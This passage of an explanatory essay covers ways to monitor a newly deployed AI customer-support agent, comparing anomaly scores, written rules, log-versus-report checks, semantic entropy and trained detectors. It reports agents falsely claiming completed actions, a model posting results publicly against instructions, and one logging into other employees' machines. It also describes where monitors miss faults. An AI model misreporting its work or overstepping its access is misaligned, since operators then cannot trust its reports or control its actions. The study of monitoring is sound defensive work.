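Both measures use the same probabilities, and a better language model wouldn't resolve the conflict. An agent comes unusually close to having Le Lan and Dinh's perfect model. If the operator can see the probabilities from which the agent sampled its reply, they know the distribution of replies to that email before the shop has any logs. They still have to choose between the total and the average, which is again a choice of reference. Flagging texts whose total falls below a fixed value compares every text with the same constant. Flagging texts whose average surprisal exceeds $c$ compares a text of $T$ tokens with the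 weight $e^{-cT}$, which shrinks as the text gets longer.

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, measured how badly total likelihood can fail. They started from a general language model, fine-tuned a copy on texts of one kind (that is, trained it further), and tried to recognise texts of other kinds. One score used likelihood alone. The other divided the general model's likelihood by the fine-tuned model's, so that a text scores high if it is better explained as general language. These are AUC values for the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, with no examples of spam in training:

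| Normal texts | Foreign texts | Likelihood alone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Short film-review sentences (SST-2) | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| Newsgroup posts | Longer film reviews (IMDB) | 0.755 | 1.000 |
| Enron emails | Spam emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Text messages | Spam text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

In the first row, likelihood alone ranked a foreign text as more normal than a newsgroup post in more than 99 pairs out of 100. The newsgroup posts were much longer, and the models gave shorter texts higher likelihoods regardless of content.

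The last row shows the opposite result. Zhang and colleagues explain that the general model represents ordinary human language, whereas spammers often misspell words on purpose to get past filters, so the model described spam poorly. When they fine-tuned it on spam, the AUC rose to 1.000. The shop can't use this method on its first morning, because the method also needs a second model fine-tuned on a collection of normal texts.

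Averaging surprisal over tokens keeps short texts from seeming more normal just because they are short, which is why *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) scores texts by perplexity, the exponential of the average surprisal. But *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) found that, in summarisation and translation, the perplexities of texts from inside and outside the training distribution overlapped heavily. For a summarisation model, one news collection from outside that distribution even had lower perplexity than the collection used in training.

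Averaging can also hide a short strange passage. If 190 tokens of a reply each have a surprisal of 2 nats and the other ten each have 8, the average is only 2.3. *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020) reports a related effect. Dividing uncertainty scores by length improved results in every test except one, in which an English-to-German translation system received French sentences. Longer sentences gave the system more chances to make an error that revealed the unfamiliar input, and dividing by length probably masked this.

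Perplexity can also produce false alarms when a detector treats predictable text as suspicious. In *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026), a paper on detecting machine-written text, a detector that used perplexity alone flagged too much formal human writing. Comparing each text with a model of human writing corrected this and raised the AUC against New York Times text from 0.838 to 0.992, but it made the detector worse at recognising text from other generators.

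### The most likely sequence is untypical

If a coin lands heads 90% of the time, the most likely sequence of 100 tosses is all heads, with probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000. Each sequence with 90 heads and ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less likely, but there are some 17 trillion such sequences, and together they have a 13% chance of occurring. Someone who saw 100 heads in a row would reasonably suspect that the coin always lands heads, yet a detector that flags low-probability sequences would rate this one as the most normal.

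Typicality corrects for this by asking whether a sequence is about as surprising as sequences from that source usually are. The usual surprise is the entropy $H$, the average surprisal per symbol. A sequence of $N$ symbols is typical if

$$\left| -\frac{1}{N}\log p(x_1,\dots,x_N) - H \right| \le \varepsilon$$

for some small tolerance $\varepsilon$. The coin has an entropy of 0.325 nats per toss. With a tolerance of 0.1, the typical sequences are those with 6 to 14 tails, which make up 87% of outcomes. All heads comes to 0.105 nats per toss and falls outside.

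*Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) explains that text sampled from a language model also comes overwhelmingly from the typical set, and differs from the single most likely text. Strange text can therefore be too predictable or too surprising, which *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (2024) calls over-typical and under-typical. If the support agent gets stuck and prints the same apology thirty times, each repetition is easy to predict from the ones before. A monitor that checks only for high surprisal would miss the loop, while a typicality test could catch it.

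*Locally Typical Sampling* (2022) points out that the standard definition of typicality requires a stationary and ergodic process. Roughly, its statistics must stay the same throughout the text, and one long sample must be representative of the whole. A support conversation that moves from a greeting to an order lookup to a refund is unlikely to meet these conditions.

Length can distort the typicality test too. *Making the Most of your Model* (2024) defines typicality for texts of varying length by total surprisal, without dividing by the number of tokens. If the shop's replies average 400 nats, a ten-token message that a parcel arrives on Tuesday, at 20 nats, is untypical only because it is short. A per-token test would accept it. On continuous scales, Le Lan and Dinh's objection still applies in full. After the change to $y = x^2$ in the earlier example, every point has the same density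 and passes the test.

### When rarity is useful

The choice of representation is therefore part of the definition of an anomaly. The shop can represent a trajectory by its tokens, by embeddings (lists of numbers that are close together for texts with similar meanings), or by a summary of actions, such as the number of refunds per bank card. The answer in Latin is rare as a string of tokens but ordinary as a summary of actions, because the agent looked up an order and replied. The forty refunds to one card are ordinary as text but stand out in the summary. The false delivery promise is common in all three representations, and would still be common if the shop also recorded whether each promise matches the delivery page.

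A defender of rarity could answer that we should choose a good representation. This often helps in practice, and Kasieczka and colleagues acknowledge that even ratio methods can benefit from well-chosen coordinates. Deep SVDD, a method for images, learns a representation for this purpose. It trains a network to place normal examples close to a central point and uses the distance from that point as the anomaly score.

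Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Assumptions in Deep Anomaly Detection*, compared anomaly detection methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They treated one class as normal and the other nine as anomalous. Deep SVDD, which trains only on normal images and gathers them around a centre, reached an AUC of 64.8%. A stronger method that also trained only on normal images reached 90.1%. A method that gathers normal images around a centre as Deep SVDD does, but also trains on random photographs from outside the ten classes, reached 95.9%. On ImageNet, a larger collection, an ordinary classifier trained with just 64 random photographs as its examples of "not normal" beat earlier detectors.

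With a good representation, rarity thus worked quite well as an anomaly signal, and a rough idea of the alternative improved detection further. The result may not transfer to agents, because the benefit seems to depend on the fine detail of photographs. Performance dropped quickly when the researchers blurred the 64 example images even slightly.

What the defender has to assume can be stated exactly. Let $z$ be the chosen representation, $p(z)$ the density of normal behaviour, $q(z)$ the density of anomalies, and $\pi$ the share of anomalies. Then

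$$P(\text{anomaly} \mid z) = \frac{\pi\,q(z)}{\pi\,q(z) + (1-\pi)\,p(z)}$$

Ranking outputs by rarity gives the correct order if $q(z)/p(z)$, the ratio of anomalous to normal density, falls whenever $p(z)$ rises. This condition holds when anomalies are spread evenly over the representation, and it can hold when they are less concentrated than normal behaviour. It fails when anomalies cluster where normal behaviour is most common, for example when a thief copies the most ordinary refund request. The representation must also preserve the difference between anomalous and normal behaviour.

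The density $p$ must also describe normal behaviour. The probabilities from the agent's own model are immediately available, but they describe what the agent tends to write, including its habitual errors.

Le Lan and Dinh consider it more coherent to divide the possible outcomes into categories and work with the probability of each category. A reversible change of scale doesn't change those probabilities, and whoever draws the categories has to decide openly which differences count. The rule against refunding more than the customer paid divides refunds into two such categories, although on the first morning the shop can't yet know how often either will occur.

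## Signals that need no record of past behaviour

The rule against refunding more than the customer paid works from the agent's first refund, because the monitor only has to compare the refund with the order. Several other signals work the same way. The monitor can compare an action with the customer's request, a step with the steps before it, the final reply with the log, or one answer with other answers to the same question.

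### Breaches of a written rule

Ko's monitor for Unix programs depended on people who wrote down what each program should do. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a language for writing such rules for agents. In their example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob, the user's son, but the agent might one day pick a different Bob. The rule comes into play just before any transfer. If the recipient is not a verified family member, the software pauses the agent until the user approves. In the same notation, the shop's refund rule would be:

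```
rule @inspect_refund
trigger refund
check refund_exceeds_price_paid
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The trigger is the event that makes the software evaluate the rule, here a refund call that the agent is about to make. The check is a small program that someone has to write. It looks up the order and returns true or false. The last instruction holds the refund until a person approves it. A rule can also stop the run, carry out a fixed action or make the language model reconsider.

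Formally, a rule $r$ has a trigger and a set of checks $P_r$. When the trigger occurs at step $i$, the agent violates the rule if

$$p(u, \tau_i) = \text{true for every } p \in P_r$$

where $u$ is the user's request and $\tau_i$ is the trajectory so far. Because every check must be true, adding a check makes a rule fire less often. If the shop also wants to catch refunds on orders the agent never looked up, it needs a second rule. Adding that check to the first rule would let through every overpayment on an order the agent did look up.

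Wang and colleagues' software completed the checks in one to three milliseconds on average, while the agents ran for 10 to 25 seconds. A monitor can therefore run the checks before every tool call, which matters when the agent can't undo the action.

The researchers tested 25 rules on a coding agent that received 750 risky instructions. The agent set out to run a program in 422 cases, and 333 of those programs broke a rule. The researchers inspected the 333 and let 58 of them, about one in six, run because they judged them harmless. One rule covered unsafe deserialisation, which means turning stored bytes back into program objects without checking them, and all 24 programs it caught were harmless. In a second test, with an agent that controls a robot, the rules prevented every dangerous action, but the share of safe tasks completed fell from 58.6% to 54.3%.

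These are good results, but the researchers wrote the coding rules from detailed descriptions of the same 25 risks, so the test measures how well rules catch dangers that somebody has already described.

Ko's specifications treated anything unlisted as a violation, whereas AgentSpec lets through anything that no rule mentions. A rule's author can recover part of Ko's protection by listing what is allowed and checking for anything not on the list. The transfer rule does this by catching any recipient missing from the family list. A similar rule stopped the robot from pouring liquid onto anything outside a list of objects that may get wet, and it alone prevented 96 dangerous scenarios. But this protection covers only events that some rule names as its trigger. If the shop gives its agent a new tool for issuing gift vouchers and writes no rule for it, the agent can give away vouchers of any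 value.

Language models can also write rules, but they have trouble getting the scope right. Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 write rules from a tenth of the scenarios and tested them on the rest. The rules caught 87% of the risky code. Some failed because they protected only the files named in o1's examples and left similar files open. Others were too broad. Given the vague instruction not to pour liquids "to prevent unsafe results", o1 banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. For the robot, the paper reports 95.56% as both the share of risky cases stopped and the precision, but a recall of 70.96%. Recall normally means the share of risky cases found, so it is unclear how many the rules missed.

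Written rules avoid the typical false alarm of rarity detectors, which is to flag something unusual but harmless, such as a support agent answering in Latin. They still raise other false alarms. A rule against refunding more than the customer paid fires when an employee agrees to refund $45 for a $40 kettle to cover the postage. Forty refunds of $45 to one bank card don't trigger the rule, because each is within the price paid.

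### Actions that the request does not explain

An $80 refund can follow every written rule and still make no sense, for example when the customer only asked about opening hours. To catch this, the monitor needs to know which actions a request justifies. If $A(I)$ is the set of actions that request $I$ justifies, the monitor flags a step when

$$a_t \notin A(I)$$

The shop can write a simple version of $A(I)$ as a table. A question about opening hours justifies no tool call, a question about a parcel justifies looking up the order, and a complaint justifies a lookup and a refund. The table is coarse, since it allows any refund after any complaint, including a refund for the wrong item. The monitor also raises a false alarm if a customer asks about opening hours and then mentions that her lamp arrived broken, unless it updates $I$ after each message.

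Nobody can write such a table for long, open-ended tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that works alone for long periods. The monitor reviews the whole trajectory as it grows, because each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something the user would not approve. It looks for signs that the model is bypassing a safety boundary or a user's constraint. It can pause the session and alert the user, who lets the work continue if the alarm was false.

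Before OpenAI built this monitor, the model was working on a public benchmark with instructions to post the results only to Slack, a messaging service. The benchmark's own instructions were to submit results to a public GitHub repository, and the model did so. A monitor that compared this action with all the text the model had read would have found an instruction authorising it. $A(I)$ therefore has to come from the people entitled to direct the agent, and a web page or tool result must not enlarge it.

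Checking that an agent's actions match the request does not help if the request itself is the problem. If a thief asks for refunds on other people's orders and the agent issues them, its actions match the request. The operator's rules therefore have to limit what a customer's request can justify.

OpenAI tested its new safeguards by replaying a small set of settings in which the model had earlier taken unwanted actions. The safeguards caught considerably more of these actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. In one missed case, the model noticed that a resource had disappeared and began logging into other machines, and also tried those of other employees, "without a good reason to do so". A careful engineer might also search neighbouring machines for a missing resource, so whether the reason was good depends on what the user would have accepted. OpenAI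 gives no counts of catches, misses or false alarms, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replay. OpenAI has kept tuning the safeguards because the first version interrupted users unnecessarily too often. If a language model does the reviewing, it can also misjudge actions because it doesn't know the operator's policies.

### Loops and work after the end

A monitor can detect a simple loop by counting. At each step $t$, it counts how often the agent has taken the same action and received the same result:

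$$R_t = \#\{s \le t : (a_s, o_s) = (a_t, o_t)\}$$

The monitor raises an alarm when $R_t$ reaches a limit $k$. Suppose the support agent looks up order 5127, gets "not found" and keeps repeating the identical lookup. With $k = 4$, the monitor raises the alarm on the fourth attempt. Because the count covers the whole trajectory, it also catches an agent that alternates between two failing calls. Help Net Security reports that Google's monitoring service also checks for such oscillating retries.

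The limit should depend on how much harm a repetition does. Four identical lookups do almost none, but a second identical refund already loses money. For refunds, the monitor should compare only the calls, before the second one goes out.

Legitimate repetition also sets off this signal. An agent that checks every minute whether a payment has cleared gets the same answer until it does, and retrying after a network failure is usually right. The count misses loops in which the agent changes some detail each time, such as looking up "5127", then "05127", then "#5127". A separate count of all failed calls in a run would catch this example, but not an agent that keeps rewording the same apology.

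Liu and colleagues give a more general definition of wasted work. A trajectory $T$ is inefficient if a shorter trajectory $T'$ achieves the same outcome ($|T'| < |T|$). This is exact, but a monitor generally can't compute it because it would have to search through everything else the agent could have done. A single unnecessary lookup also makes a run inefficient under this definition. Counting repetitions is a cruder test that a monitor can perform.

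Detecting work after the task is done needs another test, in which the monitor flags any action that changes something after a completion condition is met. For a justified complaint, the condition might be that the refund call succeeded and the customer received a reply. The monitor would then flag a second refund. If the customer replies that another plate is broken, the monitor has to reopen the task or it will raise a false alarm. The shop would struggle to write any completion condition for a request such as "help me choose a present".

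A monitor that relies on the agent to announce when it has finished each stage may interrupt runs because of the reporting format. This caused most of the interruptions in one configuration described in *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), which made progress depend on markers that the agent had to write. It ended 22.7% of runs because a marker was missing and only 1.6% because the agent claimed completion too early. The paper recommends using the agent's reports as evidence for diagnosis and, where possible, determining progress from events recorded by the surrounding software.

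### Reports that contradict the log

When the support agent writes "I have refunded your $40", the monitor can search the log for a successful refund of $40. *MCAIR* (2026), a method for detecting and correcting unfaithful reports, defines the mismatch with two yes/no values. $\phi_{\text{report}}$ is 1 if the final report claims or strongly implies that the agent completed the request. $\phi_{\text{exec}}$ is 1 if the trajectory supports that conclusion. The signal fires when

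$$\phi_{\text{report}} > \phi_{\text{exec}}$$

An agent that fails at a task still passes the test if it reports the failure. In MCAIR, a mismatch means only that the report and the log disagree, not that the agent intended to deceive. The opposite mismatch, where the agent does something and doesn't report it, can also do harm. If the agent issues a refund without mentioning it, the customer may ask again and be refunded twice.

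Some contradictions between an agent's claims and its actions are obvious. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), one agent wrote in an email that a handbook was attached, but its tool call contained no attachment. Another told a user that a flight booking was complete and entered both flights in the user's calendar as confirmed, although it had never verified the booking.

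False reports of success are common among failed runs. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, analysed 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families. In 616 of the 1,730 failures, or 36%, the agent's closing message claimed an action that had not taken place. The share ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in the retail tasks, but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani hypothesises that this check explains the difference, but telecom was the only domain of this kind, with 15 cases.

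*RUIBench* (2026) found even higher rates when coding agents operated robots. Claude Code ended 82.1% of its failed attempts by claiming completion, and Codex ended 70.9% that way. The agents made most of their false claims without looking at the scene again.

A crude text search can identify claims of success in failed conversations quite well. Advani sorted these conversations with two lists of phrases, one for claims of success, such as "successfully" and "all set", and one for admissions of failure, such as "unable". In a check of 200 conversations, this sorting matched human labels 91.5% of the time. GPT-5, given the same definitions, matched the human labels 83.5% of the time.

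The shop can build its own phrase lists on the first morning, but it doesn't know which conversations failed. Advani did, because the benchmark compared the final database with the correct one. The shop can see from its log whether a refund call succeeded, but not whether a refund was the right response. The test will therefore catch a refund that never happened but miss a refund on the wrong order. *RUIBench* illustrates this difference between completing an action and completing a task. Reporting failed actions back to the agent reduced the share of failed attempts that ended in a completion claim only from 87.5% to 81.2%.

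Advani also trained small classifiers on labelled conversations. When the best-performing setup flagged 10% of conversations, it found 72% of the false successes, and half of its flags were false alarms. A judge model performed poorly, with an AUC of at most 0.64. Classifiers trained on airline conversations did much worse on retail ones, and vice versa, with an AUC of about 0.7 at best. Recovering most of the loss took 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, which a newly opened shop doesn't have.

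In a second benchmark, where agents operated personal apps, the classifiers linked repeated attempts to place an order to failed runs in which the agent admitted failure, and repeated reading without changing anything to runs in which it claimed success. A monitor that counts only failed purchases would therefore tend to find failures that the user already knows about.

Comparing an agent's statements with its logs does not catch a false promise of two-day delivery, because the promise concerns the future and no log entry contradicts it. The comparison can also flag a true statement, such as "Your refund went through last Tuesday", if the monitor searches only today's conversation.

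### Disagreement among repeated answers

If an agent is guessing, it may guess differently the next time. Semantic entropy measures how much repeated answers differ in meaning. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) sets out the procedure. The model answers the same question $k$ times, with random sampling switched on so that the answers can vary. A second, smaller model compares them in pairs and puts two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true too. If a share $p_c$ of the answers falls in cluster $c$, the semantic entropy over $m$ clusters is

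$$H = -\sum_{c=1}^{m} p_c \ln p_c$$

Suppose the shop asks its agent ten times how long customers have to return a lamp. If nine answers mean thirty days and one means fourteen, then

$$H = -(0.9 \ln 0.9 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) \approx 0.33 \text{ nats}$$

If four mean thirty days, three mean fourteen and three mean that returns are impossible, the agent is much less settled:

$$H = -(0.4 \ln 0.4 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.3 \ln 0.3) \approx 1.09 \text{ nats}$$

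Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give $\ln 10$, or 2.30. The shop can calculate this before the first customer writes. It can also sample ten proposed tool calls without executing any of them, which costs roughly ten times as much as generating one.

High entropy is no fault when a question has many good answers. Ten different suggestions for a father's birthday present would score 2.30.

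*Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gives an example in which semantic entropy appears to detect uncertainty that token probabilities miss. A small Qwen model answered "D" to a multiple-choice question whose correct answer was B. Its token entropy was 0.000 bits, which suggests complete certainty, but five samples gave D, A, B, D and C, for a semantic entropy of 1.92 bits. However, a model that put nearly all its probability on D would almost never produce those five samples. The two measurements probably came from different sampling conditions, which weakens the example.

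The greatest weakness of semantic entropy is that it misses consistent errors, because it measures whether answers agree, not whether they are true. If the support agent wrongly promises two-day delivery in all ten answers, the entropy is 0, just as it would be if the agent had stated the correct policy ten times. Even an agent that gives the same wrong answer only 90% of the time has a $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, chance of giving it in all ten independent samples.

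Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that sampled answers often agree even when they are wrong. *Semantic Energy* (2025) reports that in some datasets, the answer was wrong in nearly half of the cases where all samples agreed. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, with five samples per question. The average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUC was 0.58. TruthfulQA is an unusually hard test for this signal because models learn the misconceptions from people and repeat them confidently.

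How well semantic entropy works also depends on the type of model. In *The Alignment Paradox* (2026), it separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of 0.78 for base models, which are trained only to predict text. For models further trained to follow instructions, the kind that usually runs an agent, the AUC was 0.51, about chance. When researchers resampled these models' confident errors ten times, 68.4% repeated the same invented name or other entity. Larger models may not help, since *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that self-consistent errors stayed as frequent or became more frequent as models grew.

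Agents add another difficulty because each step depends on what is already in the trajectory. *Pigeonholing* (2026) sampled 50 answers to each of 50 multiple-choice questions. When the conversation already contained mistakes, the answers varied less and the models tended to repeat those mistakes. If the support agent misreads an order at the third step and the monitor samples ten replies at the eighth step, all ten may repeat the misreading.

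*Confident and Wrong* (2026) ran each of four models repeatedly on 50 coding tasks. Llama 4 failed consistently on 33 tasks and GPT-5 on 19, and in such cases the wrong fixes closely resembled one another across runs. A second model can expose some of these errors, and *Too Consistent to Detect* improved detection by adding one. But on seven of the coding tasks, at least three of the four models failed, so agreement between models doesn't guarantee a correct answer either.

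### Faults made to order

Developers can train one model to recognise many faults instead of writing a separate test for each. TrajAD, which Liu and colleagues published in February 2026, is such a model, and it needs no record from the agent it monitors. Its training data come from TrajBench, a collection of good trajectories and deliberately damaged copies of them. The originals cover 13 tasks in mathematics, reasoning, programming, web navigation and the control of physical or simulated objects.

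Liu and colleagues call their three kinds of defect task failure, process inefficiency and unwarranted continuation. To make a faulty copy of a run, their software picks a step, preferably in the middle. For a task failure, it replaces the agent's thought with a flawed one or alters the tool call. For inefficiency, it inserts useless steps, such as going from A to B and back to A. For continuation, it removes a tool the agent needs, or inserts a message that the task is complete, and has the agent carry on regardless. A strong language model then writes the rest of the run so that it follows from the fault. Because the software picked the step, it can label the fault's location automatically.

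This worked for 31,742 of 34,436 originals. These copies and their originals make up the 63,484 examples. Human reviewers checked 500 of them and agreed with the labelled fault type in 96.2% of cases and with the labelled location in 94.5%.

The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on these examples and compared it with four general-purpose models not trained on the task. Recall is the share of anomalies found, and macro-F1 combines precision and recall, averaged over the normal and anomalous classes. To score on localisation, a model had to name the exact step and describe the fault in wording that partly matched the reference description.

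| Model | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 | Localisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 68.6% | 64.7% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 67.8% | 28.5% | 30.7% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.1% | 69.0% | 70.4% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 76.2% | 69.6% | 67.9% | 5.8% |
| TrajAD | 82.9% | 82.5% | 81.8% | 53.8% |

Training clearly helped, above all with localisation. Liu and colleagues conclude that general-purpose models can't localise errors at any scale, but the largest model they tested had eight billion parameters, so their results can't support that conclusion for the far larger models available in 2026. The localisation measure also favours TrajAD, because TrajAD learned during training how the reference descriptions are worded. The researchers added the requirement to describe the fault after models scored about 71.5% on step numbers alone, often without identifying the fault. Most faults were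 placed mid-run, which may have made the step easier to guess.

TrajAD's macro-F1 also varied with the amount of training data, falling from 85.3% with 50,000 examples to 81.8% with the full set. If adding similar data can lower the score by three or four points, a difference of that size between two models is weak evidence that one is better.

Half of the test trajectories were anomalous, far more than a shop should expect. If the published precision and recall are for the anomalous class, the false alarm rate is about 17%. At that rate, on a day with 50 faulty trajectories among 1,000, TrajAD would find about 41 of them and raise about 160 false alarms, so about 20% of its alarms would be correct.

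A more basic objection is that TrajBench measures only the anomalies its developers thought of. The false delivery promise does not fit easily into any of its categories, because the agent answers the email, takes no extra steps and stops on time. The categories are still broad, and arguably most agent failures do involve a mistake, wasted work or a failure to stop.

Liu and colleagues have partial evidence that TrajAD learns more than the details of particular tasks. They trained a version without any examples from the physical and simulated control tasks, then tested it on those tasks. This version reached a macro-F1 of 83.1%, compared with 70.9% for an untrained model and 83.8% for a version that had seen such tasks. Localisation transferred less well, at 38.3% against 52.5%. But the training data still contained all three categories of fault, so the test shows transfer to a new kind of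 task but doesn't test transfer to a new kind of fault. The human reviewers checked whether the labels matched the inserted faults, not whether agents fail in these ways on their own, so their review doesn't answer the objection either.

The method of construction might also reveal which trajectories are damaged. A language model wrote the steps after the fault in every damaged trajectory, while the normal trajectories kept their original endings. A detector could learn to recognise that model's writing style, which would be useless for monitoring an agent.

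Researchers could find out how serious these problems are by training the detector on two categories of fault and testing it on the third, and by testing it on failures that agents produced without help. Advani's customer-service data are closer to this second kind of failure because the agents made the 616 false claims themselves, though Advani also had to define false success before counting it.

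## Signals from comparison with other runs

If an agent gives the same wrong answer ten times, comparing its answers with each other won't reveal the error, but comparing them with another agent's might. The support agent has no history on its first morning, but the shop can find or produce other runs within an hour. It can send its test emails to a different language model, look at what the same model does in another job, run an earlier version alongside the new one, or compare copies of the agent that are answering emails at the same time. A comparison group is a set of runs used in place of the missing history.

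The monitor no longer needs a baseline of this agent's own normal behaviour, but the shop still needs somebody to decide whose behaviour counts as normal for the agent.

### Learning from runs that other agents completed

The shop could collect runs that other agents completed properly and train a detector on them. Advani (2026) tried three versions of this idea in *Trajectory Guard*. The good runs came from two public collections, one of business tasks such as banking and telecom, the other of harmless tool use. To get anomalies, Advani had GPT-5 insert one to three bad steps into good runs. In one telecom run, the customer wants international calling and a new phone, and in the damaged copy the agent also searches for applications to download.

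In the first version, Advani turned each step into an embedding, averaged the embeddings into one list of numbers per run, and looked for outliers with three standard methods. The measure was F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ and is high only if both are high:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The best method was a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and rebuild normal data. It had an F1 of 0.69, with a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.57. The other two methods had F1 scores of 0.55 and 0.53. The test contained 836 damaged runs and 1,000 good ones, so a detector that flagged every run would have had an F1 of about 0.63, higher than those two methods and only 0.06 below the best.

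As with averaged surprisal, a single bad step gets lost in the average. If nine ordinary steps have the average $v$ and a bad step $x$ joins them, the new average is

$$v + \frac{x - v}{10}$$

Averaging leaves only a tenth of the bad step's distance from the others, and two good runs can easily differ by more than that. The average also discards the sequence of the steps, so a run that refunds an order and then looks it up has the same average as one that looks it up first.

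For the second version, Advani trained a small embedding model to place each task close to its own trajectory and far from the trajectories of other tasks. This is a learned version of the table that lists which actions a request justifies. F1 rose to about 0.82. However, the model still did not account for the order of steps, and training on one log format could lower its performance on another.

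The final model adds a network that reads the steps in order, compresses them into 128 numbers and tries to rebuild the original sequence. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar sequences badly, so the rebuilding error serves as a second signal. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{matching}} + 0.5\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{rebuilding}}$$

Advani's model reached an F1 of 0.92 with both parts, 0.82 with matching alone and 0.75 with rebuilding alone. The best language-model judge in the test, Gemini Flash 1.5, reached 0.95 but took about 600 milliseconds per run, compared with 32 for Advani's model.

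The final model's precision of 0.94 and recall of 0.91 imply that it flagged about 5% of good runs. If 50 of 1,000 runs were faulty, it would find about 45 of them and raise about as many false alarms. This estimate assumes that real faults look like the ones GPT-5 inserted, and Advani acknowledges the risk of circularity. The model detected 86% and 92% of the failures in two collections from other sources, but these tests included no normal runs, so a detector that flags everything would have scored 100%. F1 fell from 0.96 for runs of two to five steps to 0.87 for runs of eleven or more, and many agents now work for hundreds of steps.

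The model learned from 5,752 good runs, and Advani used labelled anomalies to choose its threshold. A new shop has neither kind of data. It could use Advani's, but then "normal" would mean the way other agents handle banking and telecom requests.

### A profile built from tool calls

*TraceAegis* takes its normal runs from the agent it will monitor. It needs only the agent's tool calls, with their inputs, outputs and order, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record.

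One of its test agents sends patients to hospital departments. A patient with ankle pain and psychological discomfort needs both orthopaedics and psychiatry, and the agent may consult them in either order. Because the normal traces contain both orders, the software treats the two departments as interchangeable and splits the trace into two units, one that ends in orthopaedics and one that ends in psychiatry. A language model then lists the conditions under which each unit normally occurs, such as knee or arm pain for orthopaedics. The monitor flags a new trace if it contains a unit that the normal traces lack, or a known unit whose conditions are not met, such as a referral to the ear, nose and throat department for foot pain.

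The researchers collected 1,300 normal and 300 abnormal traces for this agent, and the same numbers for an agent that handles purchase requests. They don't state how many normal traces they used to build the profile. The published error rates are consistent with a test on 300 traces of each kind, which would leave about 1,000 normal traces for the profile.

With DeepSeek-V3 as its language model, TraceAegis reached an F1 of 0.965 for the hospital agent and 0.932 for the purchasing agent. Without the profile, DeepSeek-V3 reached 0.850 and 0.842. The profile helped most where the order of calls was familiar but the content was wrong. Of 150 such traces from the purchasing agent, another model, GPT-OSS-120B, detected 13 without the profile and 130 with it. In a separate exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis detected 132 of 140 sequences that the company's testers had tampered with, but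 the paper doesn't report the number of false alarms in that exercise.

The operator of a new agent can produce the necessary data before launch. The researchers wrote large numbers of symptom descriptions and purchase requests and recorded what the agents did with them. The shop's staff could similarly write test emails. This method works well when the agent follows a fixed workflow, as all three agents in these tests did. The support agent follows a nearly fixed workflow for lookups and refunds, but not in its conversations.

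The recorded traces also have to be clean, because later data can, by design, add relations between tools but not remove them. If one of the shop's test runs refunds an order before looking it up, the profile may treat the two calls as interchangeable, and later correct runs wouldn't undo this.

### Choosing the comparison group

Agents with more freedom differ widely even when nothing is wrong. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (2026) sorts 126 configurations of coding agents into five types. The typical run has 10 turns in the shortest type and 44 in the longest. The same software can produce different types with different models. The mini-swe-agent framework produced short, simple runs with weak models and longer, more deliberate ones with strong models. A monitor that compared a strong model with weak ones might therefore flag the strong model's thoroughness as an anomaly.

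*Taxi* (Dar, 2026), a technical report from the security company Rival, found that runs were more alike when they shared a task than when they shared a model. Four models each judged which of the same 2,737 warnings from software that scans code for vulnerabilities were real. Dar counted how often each kind of behaviour occurred in a run and compared these counts by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two runs have the same mix of behaviours. Two different models working on the same warning scored 0.58. One model working on two different warnings scored 0.29, barely more than the 0.23 for unrelated runs.

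The task affected a run much more than the model did. This suggests that a second model answering the same emails would be a better comparison for the shop than the same model doing another job. But the result comes from one narrow kind of task, in which every model had the same tools and instructions. Agents with different tools would probably differ more.

Similarity isn't the only consideration, because each comparison can reveal only what differs between the groups.

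| Comparison group | What it can expose | What it tends to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Other models on the same emails | One model's habit of promising fast delivery | A false promise that comes from the shop's own instructions |
| The same model in other jobs | Behaviour that refunds or this shop's data provoke | The model's general habits |
| An earlier version on the same emails | Whatever the update changed | Faults older than the update |
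| Copies running at the same time | One run that a planted instruction diverted | Anything that most copies do |

After an overnight update, a shop can send the same fifty test emails to the old and new versions of its agent. Differences between the runs then can't be due to changes in customer emails, and the staff can read all fifty pairs in an afternoon.

The records also have to be comparable. *OpenClawBench* (2026), a collection of agent runs, found that different models may use different names for the same search tool. It matched these names before comparing behaviour, so that logging differences would not be mistaken for behavioural ones.

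### From single actions to a reading list

*Hodoscope* compares groups of runs action by action and produces a list for a person to read and judge.

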